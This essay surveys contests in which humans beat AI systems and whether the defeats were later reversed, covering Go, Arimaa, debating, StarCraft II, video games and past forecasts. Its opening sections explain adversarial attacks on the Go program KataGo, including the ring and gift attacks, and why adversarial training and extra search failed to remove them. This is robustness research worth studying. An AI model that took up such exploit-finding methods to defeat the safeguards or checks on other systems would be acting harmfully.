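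The first adversary exploited a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost every game. When they trained a new adversary against this version, it learned the *cyclic attack*.

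In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19×19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. Players call a group dead if it is still on the board but its owner can no longer save it from capture.

The attack starts with a small group that looks dead. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90 per cent before move 10 because the adversary had opened so badly. At move 20, the adversary started a compact group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it with stones that eventually joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly placed stones around the outside of the ring, trapping it between the small group inside and the new stones outside.

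For more than 100 moves, KataGo could easily have saved the ring. The researchers think that someone with only a few months' experience of Go might have found the right move. After move 189 it was too late, and KataGo lost the ring and therefore the game. In most games of this kind, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

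The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Yet over more than 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Professionals would easily beat it, even though they lose to KataGo.

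People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the people who can win this way amateurs.

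The adversary arguably had an unfair chance to practise, because it played about a million games, most of them against copies of KataGo that never learned from them. A human champion might also turn out to have odd weaknesses if an opponent could play a million games against them without the champion learning anything. But Pelrine needed only some game records to learn the method, and human players at KataGo's level don't make the error it exploits.

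### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails when the group loops around and connects to itself. Such rings are normally very rare, so self-play would have given the network few examples to learn from.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They took positions from real games and moved a stone or changed its colour, which broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few groups of values in the network's 26th layer. The same values changed when Wu later trained KataGo on ring positions. These values are closely linked to the error, though it may start elsewhere.

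KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results layer by layer. If this design caused the problem, a network that can relate distant points directly might avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go program with such a network, called a *vision transformer*. They estimate that the program plays at the level of the best humans when it examines 32,768 positions a move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

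Switching to a transformer didn't help. Even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move, a retrained adversary won 78 per cent of its games with another ring-based attack. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the program when it examined fewer positions, though a novice-level player would normally win none.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the mistake never shows up in the training games. Even a very strong player may not meet some situations in self-play, because it never creates them. The transformer result doesn't quite rule out network design as a cause, though. The transformer had less than a seventieth of the training compute of KataGo's May 2024 version, and they accept that a much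 deeper one might do better.

### Training KataGo on its defeats

A team that loses can add its defeats to the training data, and Wu did so in December 2022. From then on, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with a ring attack already under way. Wu later added other examples that players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This was enough to reduce the original adversary's win rate to zero.

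Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended KataGo, and the adversary's win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent. The extra training took 8 per cent of the compute used for the defended program. The adversary still built rings, which differed only slightly from the earlier ones.

They also found the *gift attack*, which exploits a different weakness and won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when it examined 512 positions a move. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Normally it could take one stone back at once, but the adversary arranges the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

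In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, KataGo had used almost twice as much training compute as the version that Wang and colleagues first attacked. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which built larger rings and won 75 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. The original adversary had won 97 per cent at that setting in 2022, so the extra compute and data had probably helped, but KataGo still lost most games to an opponent that played poor Go.

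Wu had devoted only a tiny share of training to the problem, so Tseng and colleagues tried a much larger share. Starting from the 2022 version, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. It learned to beat every adversary it had trained against. But when the researchers trained the adversary once more, it won 59 per cent of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. The adversary had used about a quarter as much training compute as the defended program.

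This defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original 2022 version won 66 per cent of its games against the defended version, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The researchers had accepted that risk because they cared more about worst-case performance, but a team that wanted to win normal matches would have a reason not to use the defence.

The experiments suggest that data from a defeat can easily prevent the same defeat, but that KataGo doesn't learn to handle the attack in general. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. An amateur who understands the trick can defend against it almost every time by capturing the inner group before the outer stones close in.

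Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. They also suggest new training methods, including some that try to approach a strategy no opponent can exploit, as Libratus's designers did in poker. Another possibility is to update the program while its opponents are still learning how to beat it. Libratus did something similar with its overnight repairs, whereas KataGo did not change during these tests.

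### What more search achieved

Designers can also give a losing program more time to search. The table shows how often the adversaries won at two levels of search. The last column converts the change in win rate into the Elo points KataGo gained against each adversary per tenfold increase in search.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search | KataGo's gain per tenfold increase |
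|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 positions | 72% at 10 million | 135 |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 230 |
| May 2024 | Larger rings | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 125 |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 100 |
| After nine rounds | New adversary trained separately | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 890 |

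More search helped in every case. With it, the December 2023 version went from losing most of its games to winning a clear majority, and the adversary in the last row won almost none. But the December 2023 version is already superhuman when it searches only 64 positions a move, and it still lost more than a quarter of its games to an adversary when it searched a thousand times as many.

Extra search also helped much less than usual against the other four adversaries. Wang and colleagues estimate that when an early KataGo network plays other KataGo networks, it gains about 830 points from a fiftyfold increase in search, or roughly 490 per tenfold increase. Games between related programs probably exaggerate that gain, but a ring attack seems to remove at least half of the normal benefit.

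One reason is that the network guides the search. If the network rates a ring as safe, little of the search goes to the moves that would capture it. The adversary can also set its trap further ahead. The last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo searched 1,600 positions a move, and 8.4 moves before it when KataGo searched 10 million.

Searching 10 million positions already takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. At the rate in the first row, the 2022 version would need about 16 times as much search to draw level, or most of a day per move. That estimate may be optimistic, since the win rate at 10 million comes from only 50 games. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when allowed to search a billion.

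Search and extra training made the attacks harder for people to carry out. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website, describes how Pelrine tried the newer attacks on the December 2023 version of KataGo. One ring attack failed more than 20 times before it worked when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. Pelrine found the larger rings easier and won at 4,096 positions after two failures. The gift attack worked when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 positions failed.

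These tests end with the May 2024 version, so they don't show whether KataGo was still vulnerable in 2026. By May 2024, the weakness had persisted through at least 17 months of training aimed at removing it, longer than the 15 months Deep Blue's designers took to beat Kasparov after losing to him.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with a two-stone head start

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting every game with two extra stones on the board. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits this important condition. The Korean journalist 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, but mentioned the two stones in the same sentence.

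Shin had hoped to win all three games but lost the first one heavily. He told reporters that after that loss he thought even one win would be difficult. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he then gave up his riskier style and concentrated on protecting his head start. In the second game, he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that quickly settled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He came under pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

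Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes it as a steady contest for territory without a major fight. KataGo had changed its opening from the first two games, but this didn't draw him into the kind of complicated battle that suits a program.

A handicap match measures the gap in strength between two players. If they win equally often when one starts with two extra stones, that player is about two stones weaker. The Ing Cup's handicaps had measured the weakness of early programs in the same way. Shin's result fits a gap of roughly two stones between the best human and KataGo, but with only three games, his true chance of winning at that handicap could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent.

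Shin would probably have lost without the two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报 values the two stones at about 17 points, and 信報財經新聞 puts his lead at the start of the last game at 18.5. If the handicap was worth 18.5 points, KataGo made up 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. These gains overstate its advantage somewhat, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the game simple. The programs estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99 per cent at the start of a game, presumably on the assumption that he would then play as well as a program, but he lost one of the three games.

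The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game, followed by a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. This probably mattered less than the stones. KataGo could examine up to about 55,000 positions in 20 seconds at the speed Wang and colleagues give for a high-end home computer, and they estimate that even the 2022 version became superhuman at around 128 positions a move. More time might still have made it stronger.

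Pelrine's games show how far average strength and worst-case strength can differ. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone head start to win a close match against KataGo, while Pelrine could give a version of the program nine stones and still win. The version Shin played had trained for more than three years longer, but no plausible difference between the versions could explain a gap of 11 stones in ordinary strength.

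### What people have learned from Go programs

Since AlphaGo's wins, people have come to study Go with strong programs. According to Wang and colleagues, professionals and amateurs have used KataGo for practice games and analysis since its release in 2019. The simplest version of the argument for machines assumes that a human champion has to improve without help, but champions can now learn from these programs. Designers keep improving their programs too, though, and after seven years of access to KataGo, the best player in the world still needed a head start.

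People don't seem to have found the ring attack through all that practice. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used it before their adversary found it. Several people learned to win with it once they could study the adversary's games.

Players' respect for the programs may have made the weakness harder to find. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves an unsafe group undefended, human opponents assume the program has already worked out an answer. Players try to avoid such fights, which is usually wise against KataGo. But a ring attack succeeds because KataGo leaves a group undefended when it has no answer.

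## How many machine defeats were later reversed

Go alone could supply several entries in a count of reversals. The rule used determines whether Go counts as a reversal, a defeat that still stands or neither.

The table below lists tasks at which a machine lost a public contest, played on even terms, to champions, professionals or people of similar standing. Each task appears once, however often machines lost at it. A defeat counts as reversed if a machine from the same designers or the same field later beat opponents who were at least as good. Go is excluded because AlphaGo won its matches with Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, Shin's match was not on even terms, and the people who used the ring attack were not top players. The list is surely incomplete, because nobody keeps a register of such contests.

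| Task | Machines lost | Later result | Years since last loss | Same rules and opponents? | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1989, 1990, 1996 | Won, 1997 | 1.2 | Yes, compared with 1996 | More chess knowledge, twice the speed |
| Draughts | 1992 | Won, January 1995 | 2.4 | Same rules, new opponent | Larger endgame databases |
| Arimaa | Every year from 2004 to 2014 | Won, 2015 | 1 | Same rules, defenders chosen each year | Better search and evaluation |
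| Poker (two players, no limit) | 2015 | Won, 2017 | 1.7 | Longer match, two of four players the same | New algorithms, more compute |
| Dota 2 | 2018 | Won, 2019 | 0.6 | New opponents, 17 heroes | Eight times the training compute |
| StarCraft II | January 2019 | No second match | – | – | – |
| Debating | February 2019 | No second debate | – | – | – |
| Gran Turismo | July 2021 | Won, October 2021 | 0.3 | Same format | Practice in traffic, larger network |
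| Heuristic programming | 2025 | Won, 2026 | 1 | Longer contest, new problem | New model, more test-time compute |
| Table tennis | April 2025 | Mostly beat women, mostly lost to men, 2026 | – | New opponents | Retraining, larger networks, new parts |
| Half-marathon | 2025 | Won, 2026 | 1 | Special rules for robots | Longer legs, better cooling |

Machines reversed eight of the 11 defeats. Even if these tasks were a random sample of all such defeats, the true share could be from about 40 to 90 per cent. Changing the rule produces almost as wide a range.

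| Rule | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Also accept Ace's partial success and a high StarCraft ranking | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Reject the restricted wins in Dota 2 and running | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Add weaker opponents, handicap matches and tests outside contests | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Count defeats instead of tasks, and ask who won the next contest | 7 of 20 | 35% |

The fourth row adds five cases. Machines came out ahead in two of them, ordinary Go and the informatics olympiad for school students. No comparable reversal is on record for the other three, which are ring attacks in Go, Shin's handicap match and the learning of unfamiliar video games.

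The last row is the most useful for judging how a machine that has just lost will do in its next match. It counts OpenAI Five's August 2018 defeats as one and leaves out table tennis because Ace split its next two matches against professionals. More than half of the 20 defeats come from Arimaa, where ten were followed by another defeat a year later.

The waiting times also depend on which defeat they are measured from. In the eight reversed cases, the win came a median of one year after the most recent defeat. Measured from the first defeat in the table, the average wait is 3.2 years, mainly because chess took almost eight years and Arimaa 11. For draughts, the wait ends with Chinook's narrow win over Don Lafferty in January 1995 (one win and 31 draws), rather than its clearer victory in 1996.

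### Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002. According to Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue prompted Syed to design a game that would be enjoyable for people, playable with a chess set, and difficult for computers. Each player has 16 pieces, ranked from an elephant down to eight rabbits, and wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. A turn consists of up to four steps. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a piece on one of four trap squares leaves the board unless a friendly piece is next to it.

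A player can combine four steps in so many ways that there are about 17,000 possible moves a turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and almost 300 million lines of play after each player has moved once. Wu points out that a large number of moves doesn't favour people by itself, since they have to cope with it too. But pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly, and a person can plan ahead and keep using the same judgements about parts of it. Captures are also harder to force than in chess. A program therefore has to judge quiet positions well, and that judgement was difficult to write into an evaluation function.

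In 2003, Syed announced a $10,000 prize for a program that could defeat the top human at Arimaa before 2020 (Syed, 2015). In the yearly challenge, the best program played three selected people. According to the game's official website, the program had to run on an off-the-shelf computer with no specialised hardware. That excluded anything like Deep Blue's chips or the supercomputer behind Libratus.

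Machines won five of 52 games in the first six challenges and ten of 45 in the next five. The trend was upward but hard to see at the time because results fluctuated from year to year. The programs won three games in 2010, one in 2011, three in 2012 and one in 2013. In 2014 they won two of nine, no better than in 2009. In 2015 the program Sharp won seven of nine.

David Wu, who later created KataGo, wrote Sharp. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David J. Wu* records that Sharp had also qualified by winning the computer tournaments of 2011 and 2014, and had lost to the humans both times. The scores of 2014 and 2015 imply a swing of about 435 Elo points, with a standard error of about 200. In fast games against its own older versions, Sharp gained 400 points over the same year. The two figures probably agree by coincidence, since games between related programs tend to exaggerate progress. Wu thinks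 Sharp needed some luck to win, and says only that it was at least close to the level of top players. A program exactly as good as its opponents would win seven or more games out of nine about 9 per cent of the time.

Most of Sharp's improvement came from better methods. Strong chess programs save time by searching unpromising moves less deeply and returning to them only if they turn out better than expected. This works only if the program can tell beforehand which moves are unpromising, and Arimaa programs had gained little from it until Wu found better ways to rank moves. Wu also made major improvements to the evaluation function. Faster hardware can't explain much of the improvement. If desktop computers had become 38 per cent faster that year, the long-run rate for chess systems, the extra speed would have been worth about 34 rating points, based on how much chess programs have historically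 gained from faster hardware.

The human lead at Arimaa lasted 11 years partly because the game was difficult and partly because few people were writing programs for it. David Fotland's program Bomb won every computer championship until 2008, although he had stopped working on it after 2005, so for about three years nobody wrote a better one. IBM funded work on chess and OpenAI funded work on Dota 2, but Arimaa had only a small prize and a few enthusiasts. If more people had worked on it, programs might well have won some years earlier on the same desktop computers.

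### Project Debater and AlphaStar

Neither of the tasks in the table that machines lost in 2019 led to a rematch, for quite different reasons.

IBM's Project Debater built its speeches from passages it found in about 400 million newspaper articles. On 11 February 2019, in San Francisco, it debated Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the world debating championships, arguing that governments should subsidise preschools. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, and whoever changed more minds in the audience would win. Natarajan won, as support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 per cent and opposition rose from 13 to 30 per cent.

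The scoring helped Natarajan, though, because Project Debater could gain support only from the 21 per cent who did not already agree with it, while he could try to persuade the other 79 per cent. The result might have been different if the machine had argued the less popular side, and one vote on one topic is a very small sample.

IBM held no public rematch. The project's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that board games lie within AI's "comfort zone" and debating outside it, partly because people judge a debate subjectively. But a later study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than people in 64 per cent of the debates where the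 two sides were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as people.

GPT-4 beat ordinary members of an online panel, so its wins don't reverse the defeat by Natarajan. Newer models would probably do better, and one might beat a champion debater in front of an audience. Until someone arranges that contest, debating stays in the table as an unreversed defeat.

AlphaStar's defeat is a weaker example. Before that defeat, in December 2018, DeepMind's program had beaten the StarCraft II professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Korzekwa notes that the comparison with people depends on whether a program may give commands faster than a person can. The December version could also see the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it.

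For a live game in January 2019, DeepMind used a new version of AlphaStar that had to control the camera and had trained for only seven days. MaNa won by repeatedly threatening its base with a few units in a flying transport, which kept drawing AlphaStar's army back to defend. The added difficulty of controlling the camera, the shorter training, and MaNa's experience from five earlier games against related versions could each have contributed to the loss.

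By October 2019 a later version, which used the camera and had a limit on its speed, had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public server. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. This ranking is strong evidence of its average strength, but the remaining 0.2 per cent included the players it would have had to beat to be superhuman. DeepMind never arranged a full match against a reigning world champion. If a single game doesn't count as a defeat, removing StarCraft from the table leaves eight reversals out of ten.

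### Learning an unfamiliar video game

Every machine in the table prepared for one particular task. In 2026 Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argued that people were still better at learning a game they had never seen. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their proposed test, in which a machine must play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a human would need. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* puts that time at perhaps tens of hours a game. Togelius and colleagues wrote that researchers were "nowhere near solving" this and "not even seriously attempting" it.

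An experiment published in February 2026 supported them. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI models with 106 people on simplified versions of 100 popular games. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes each. The models could not keep up in real time, so the researchers paused the game after every second of play. Even so, the best model reached only 8.5 per cent of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and did worst on those that required memory, planning or working out unstated rules.

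Those models are now old, and results on another test, ARC-AGI-3, changed very quickly during the year. The test is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions or a stated goal. Its human baseline comes from a study of 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test appeared in March. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, with figures for the standard setup from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra.

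| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With an adapter from OpenAI, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter raised the model's score by more than 35 percentage points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000. This is strong evidence that memory helps, because the model itself stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels.

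In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test had understated GPT-5.6's ability by discarding its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it uses one standard setup so that comparisons between companies are fair. Both positions are reasonable, but a test of whether machines can now match people should let the machine keep its memory, since the human players keep theirs. On the standard setup alone, models' scores rose from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent in about eight months.

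Leading models had also been poor at learning from practice. The research group Epoch AI had them play the board game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, with the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. Their scores stayed flat, far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, Epoch AI has found that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three newer models are the first to improve substantially over ten games.

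Commercial video games remain harder. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a system that sees only the screen, works a keyboard and mouse in real time, and finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. It had trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, which Togelius's test would not allow. It also finished a Cyberpunk expansion that was not in its training data, but an expansion shares most of its controls and rules with the original game. Zou claims that the system made progress in entirely new games, but not that it finished them, and attributes its recurring failures to problems with memory and with learning during play.

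General-purpose models need less preparation but are slow. GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal on its own for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. K.K. (2026) reports in *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略*, on the Japanese site Game\*Spark, that the run took 23 hours and 38 minutes, but under two hours on the game's clock. Portal came out in 2007, so the model's training data probably included plenty about its puzzles.

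Whether a defeat is reversed can also depend on the difficulty setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of attempts at the basic level. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that they win at most 20 per cent at the hardest level.

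None of these results passes the test that Togelius and colleagues proposed, so humans still led in learning new commercial games at human speed in early December 2026, though they had lost their lead in slow, turn-based puzzles. The statement that researchers were nowhere near a solution looked too pessimistic within the year.

### How contests get into the record

Designers usually decide when to play, and they prefer to wait until they have a chance of winning. The public therefore sees mostly narrow defeats, which are easier to reverse. This raises the share of defeats that are later reversed and makes the wait for a win look shorter. Arimaa is the best check on this effect because the best program had to play every year, ready or not. Machines lost for 11 years. If they had played only in 2014 and 2015, Arimaa would look like another game in which a machine lost and then won a year later.

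Ending the contests after a win also makes machines look stronger than they are. IBM retired Deep Blue, OpenAI retired OpenAI Five, and the Arimaa challenge closed as soon as Sharp won it. Suppose a machine has only a 30 per cent chance in each match, and its designers keep trying until they win. They have an 83 per cent chance of winning within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). If they then retire the machine, the result counts as a reversal, although the human would still be the favourite in a sixth match. In most of the games in the table, later machines became so strong that this no longer matters, but it does matter for Dota 2, where human teams had begun to find a winning plan when OpenAI retired the system.

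The way failures are recorded can make the share of reversals too high or too low. A team whose machine does badly in private never announces a match, so that human lead is missing from the table. A small public defeat that nobody followed up is also easy to forget, whereas every account of Deep Blue's victory mentions its earlier loss. Adding five such forgotten or private defeats to the table would lower the share of reversals from 73 to 50 per cent. The share can also be too low, because a famous project that its owner dropped, like Project Debater, stays in the table as an unreversed defeat even after the technology has improved.

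A record of defeats understates how often machines have overtaken humans, because some machines won without losing first. DeepMind, for example, did not challenge a Go champion until AlphaGo was good enough to win. Recent defeats add to the understatement, because designers have had little time to respond. Shin's match with KataGo was less than five months old in early December 2026, and Sony was still improving Ace.

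In all nine tasks where a machine entered another contest, it won at least some of the time. This does not make a later win nearly certain, because the figure mostly covers machines whose designers expected to succeed. Teams seldom enter another contest if they have no hope of winning, or risk a further match once they have won.

Negotiated conditions usually favour whoever sets them. The short list of heroes in Dota 2 and the separate lanes in Beijing helped machines, which raised the count of reversed defeats. Arimaa's limit on hardware helped people and probably delayed the reversal. Organisers can sometimes decide the outcome through the conditions they choose. For example, if the pass mark on ARC-AGI-3 had been 90 per cent, GPT-6 Astra would have passed or failed in September depending on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning.

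## How well people predicted the end of human leads

Forecasts have an advantage over a list of past reversals because forecasters didn't know how the contests would end. Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people mostly remember the ones that turned out to be very wrong or strikingly right. Surveys are better evidence, since they record what a whole group expected.

### David Levy's bet

At an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* reports that Levy bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match in that time, and that the stake later doubled. In August 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, and won 3.5–1.5. The program ran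 on a mainframe computer, according to Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

Levy won the bet, but he was certain that a computer would eventually be world champion, as he told the magazine *Omni* in an interview reproduced in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He kept beating programs until 1989, when he lost a match to Deep Thought in London, 21 years after McCarthy had predicted that a program would beat him within ten. By then he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and Deep Thought's team had just added 30 terms to its evaluation function.

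The 1978 score would have been a misleading guide to how long Levy's lead would last. Chess 4.7 took 30 per cent of the points, which implies a deficit of about 147 Elo points. At the historical rate of 38 to 50 points a year, programs should have caught up with Levy in 1981 or 1982. They probably did in general playing strength, but Levy still beat the comparably strong Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984. A forecast from ratings would have been roughly right about strength but seven or eight years too early about when Levy would lose. The five games of 1978 are a small sample, but a human's skill at exploiting machines can clearly extend a lead by years.

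### Forecasts with dates

Several other well-known forecasts named a date or a number of years.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Machine's win | Actual wait divided by forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Computers ahead of people at chess in ten years | 1997 | 4 |
| John McCarthy, 1968 | A program able to beat Levy within ten years | 1989 | 2.1 |
| Deep Thought's designers, 1990 | A win over Kasparov perhaps as soon as 1992 | 1997 | 3.5 |
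| Piet Hut, 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years or more before computers beat people at Go | 2016 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI, June 2018 | Aim to beat top Dota 2 professionals in August 2018 | April 2019 | 5 |

The AI researchers in the table all expected a win too soon. Some were stating hopes as much as forecasts, and OpenAI (2018) added, "We may not succeed". Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, was the only one from outside AI and the only one who expected a win later than it came. He made his remark to a New York Times reporter, who recalled it after AlphaGo's victory in an article that Deccan Herald carried.

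Hut's view had expert support in 1997. David Fotland, who had already written one of the strongest Go programs and later wrote the Arimaa program Bomb, thought brute-force search was worthless for Go. ChessBase's *Forget chess* instead predicted that a brute-force solution would come before any breakthrough in simulating human intuition, because that had happened in chess. AlphaGo combined search with networks that had learned to judge positions, so both sides were partly right about the method.

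Better evidence about the date appeared later. In 2007, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* describes how, in March 2013, the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, with a four-stone head start. Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year for decades, so a simple extrapolation would have predicted an even match in 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The extrapolation was partly lucky, because it rests on one game against a player well past his best. Still, a trend measured in games against people gave a much better date than experts did in 1997.

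After OpenAI Five lost two Dota 2 games in August 2018, Kasparov said the bots would eventually "get there, and sooner than expected". Eight months later they beat the world champions, though in games limited to a short list of heroes. Because Kasparov gave no date, hardly any result could have proved him wrong. But he had some evidence, because OpenAI reports that its system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both lost games.

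Predicting that machines would eventually win was easier than predicting when, although whether they would win at all was once controversial. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts in 1984 couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. Deep Blue did so 13 years later. The dated forecasts in the table were wrong by factors of two to five. If errors of that size are typical, a win forecast to be ten years away could be anywhere from two to fifty years away.

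### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and showed each milestone to a random subset of at least 24 people. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average probability reached 50 per cent as the group's forecast.

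The table shows seven of the milestones that are contests or direct comparisons with human players.

| Milestone | Forecast | Situation in late 2026 | Exact conditions tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds: beat the best players on new levels | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023; no later win known | In a dedicated competition |
| Poker: play well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Libratus beat leading professionals at the two-player game in 2017 | Never |
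| StarCraft II: win at least half of games against the best players, playing from a video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 | Never |
| Running: beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2028 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 | Never |
| Random video game: match a novice after under ten minutes' play | 2028 | Models were far behind people in a February 2026 test | Not exactly |
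| Go: beat the best players after practising on no more games than they have played | 2034 | No known attempt | Never |
| Putnam mathematics contest: match the best students | 2050 | A model beat the best student's score on past problems | On past problems only |

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey, so the Go question was about a program that could win without training on far more games than a human plays. Respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's whole life.

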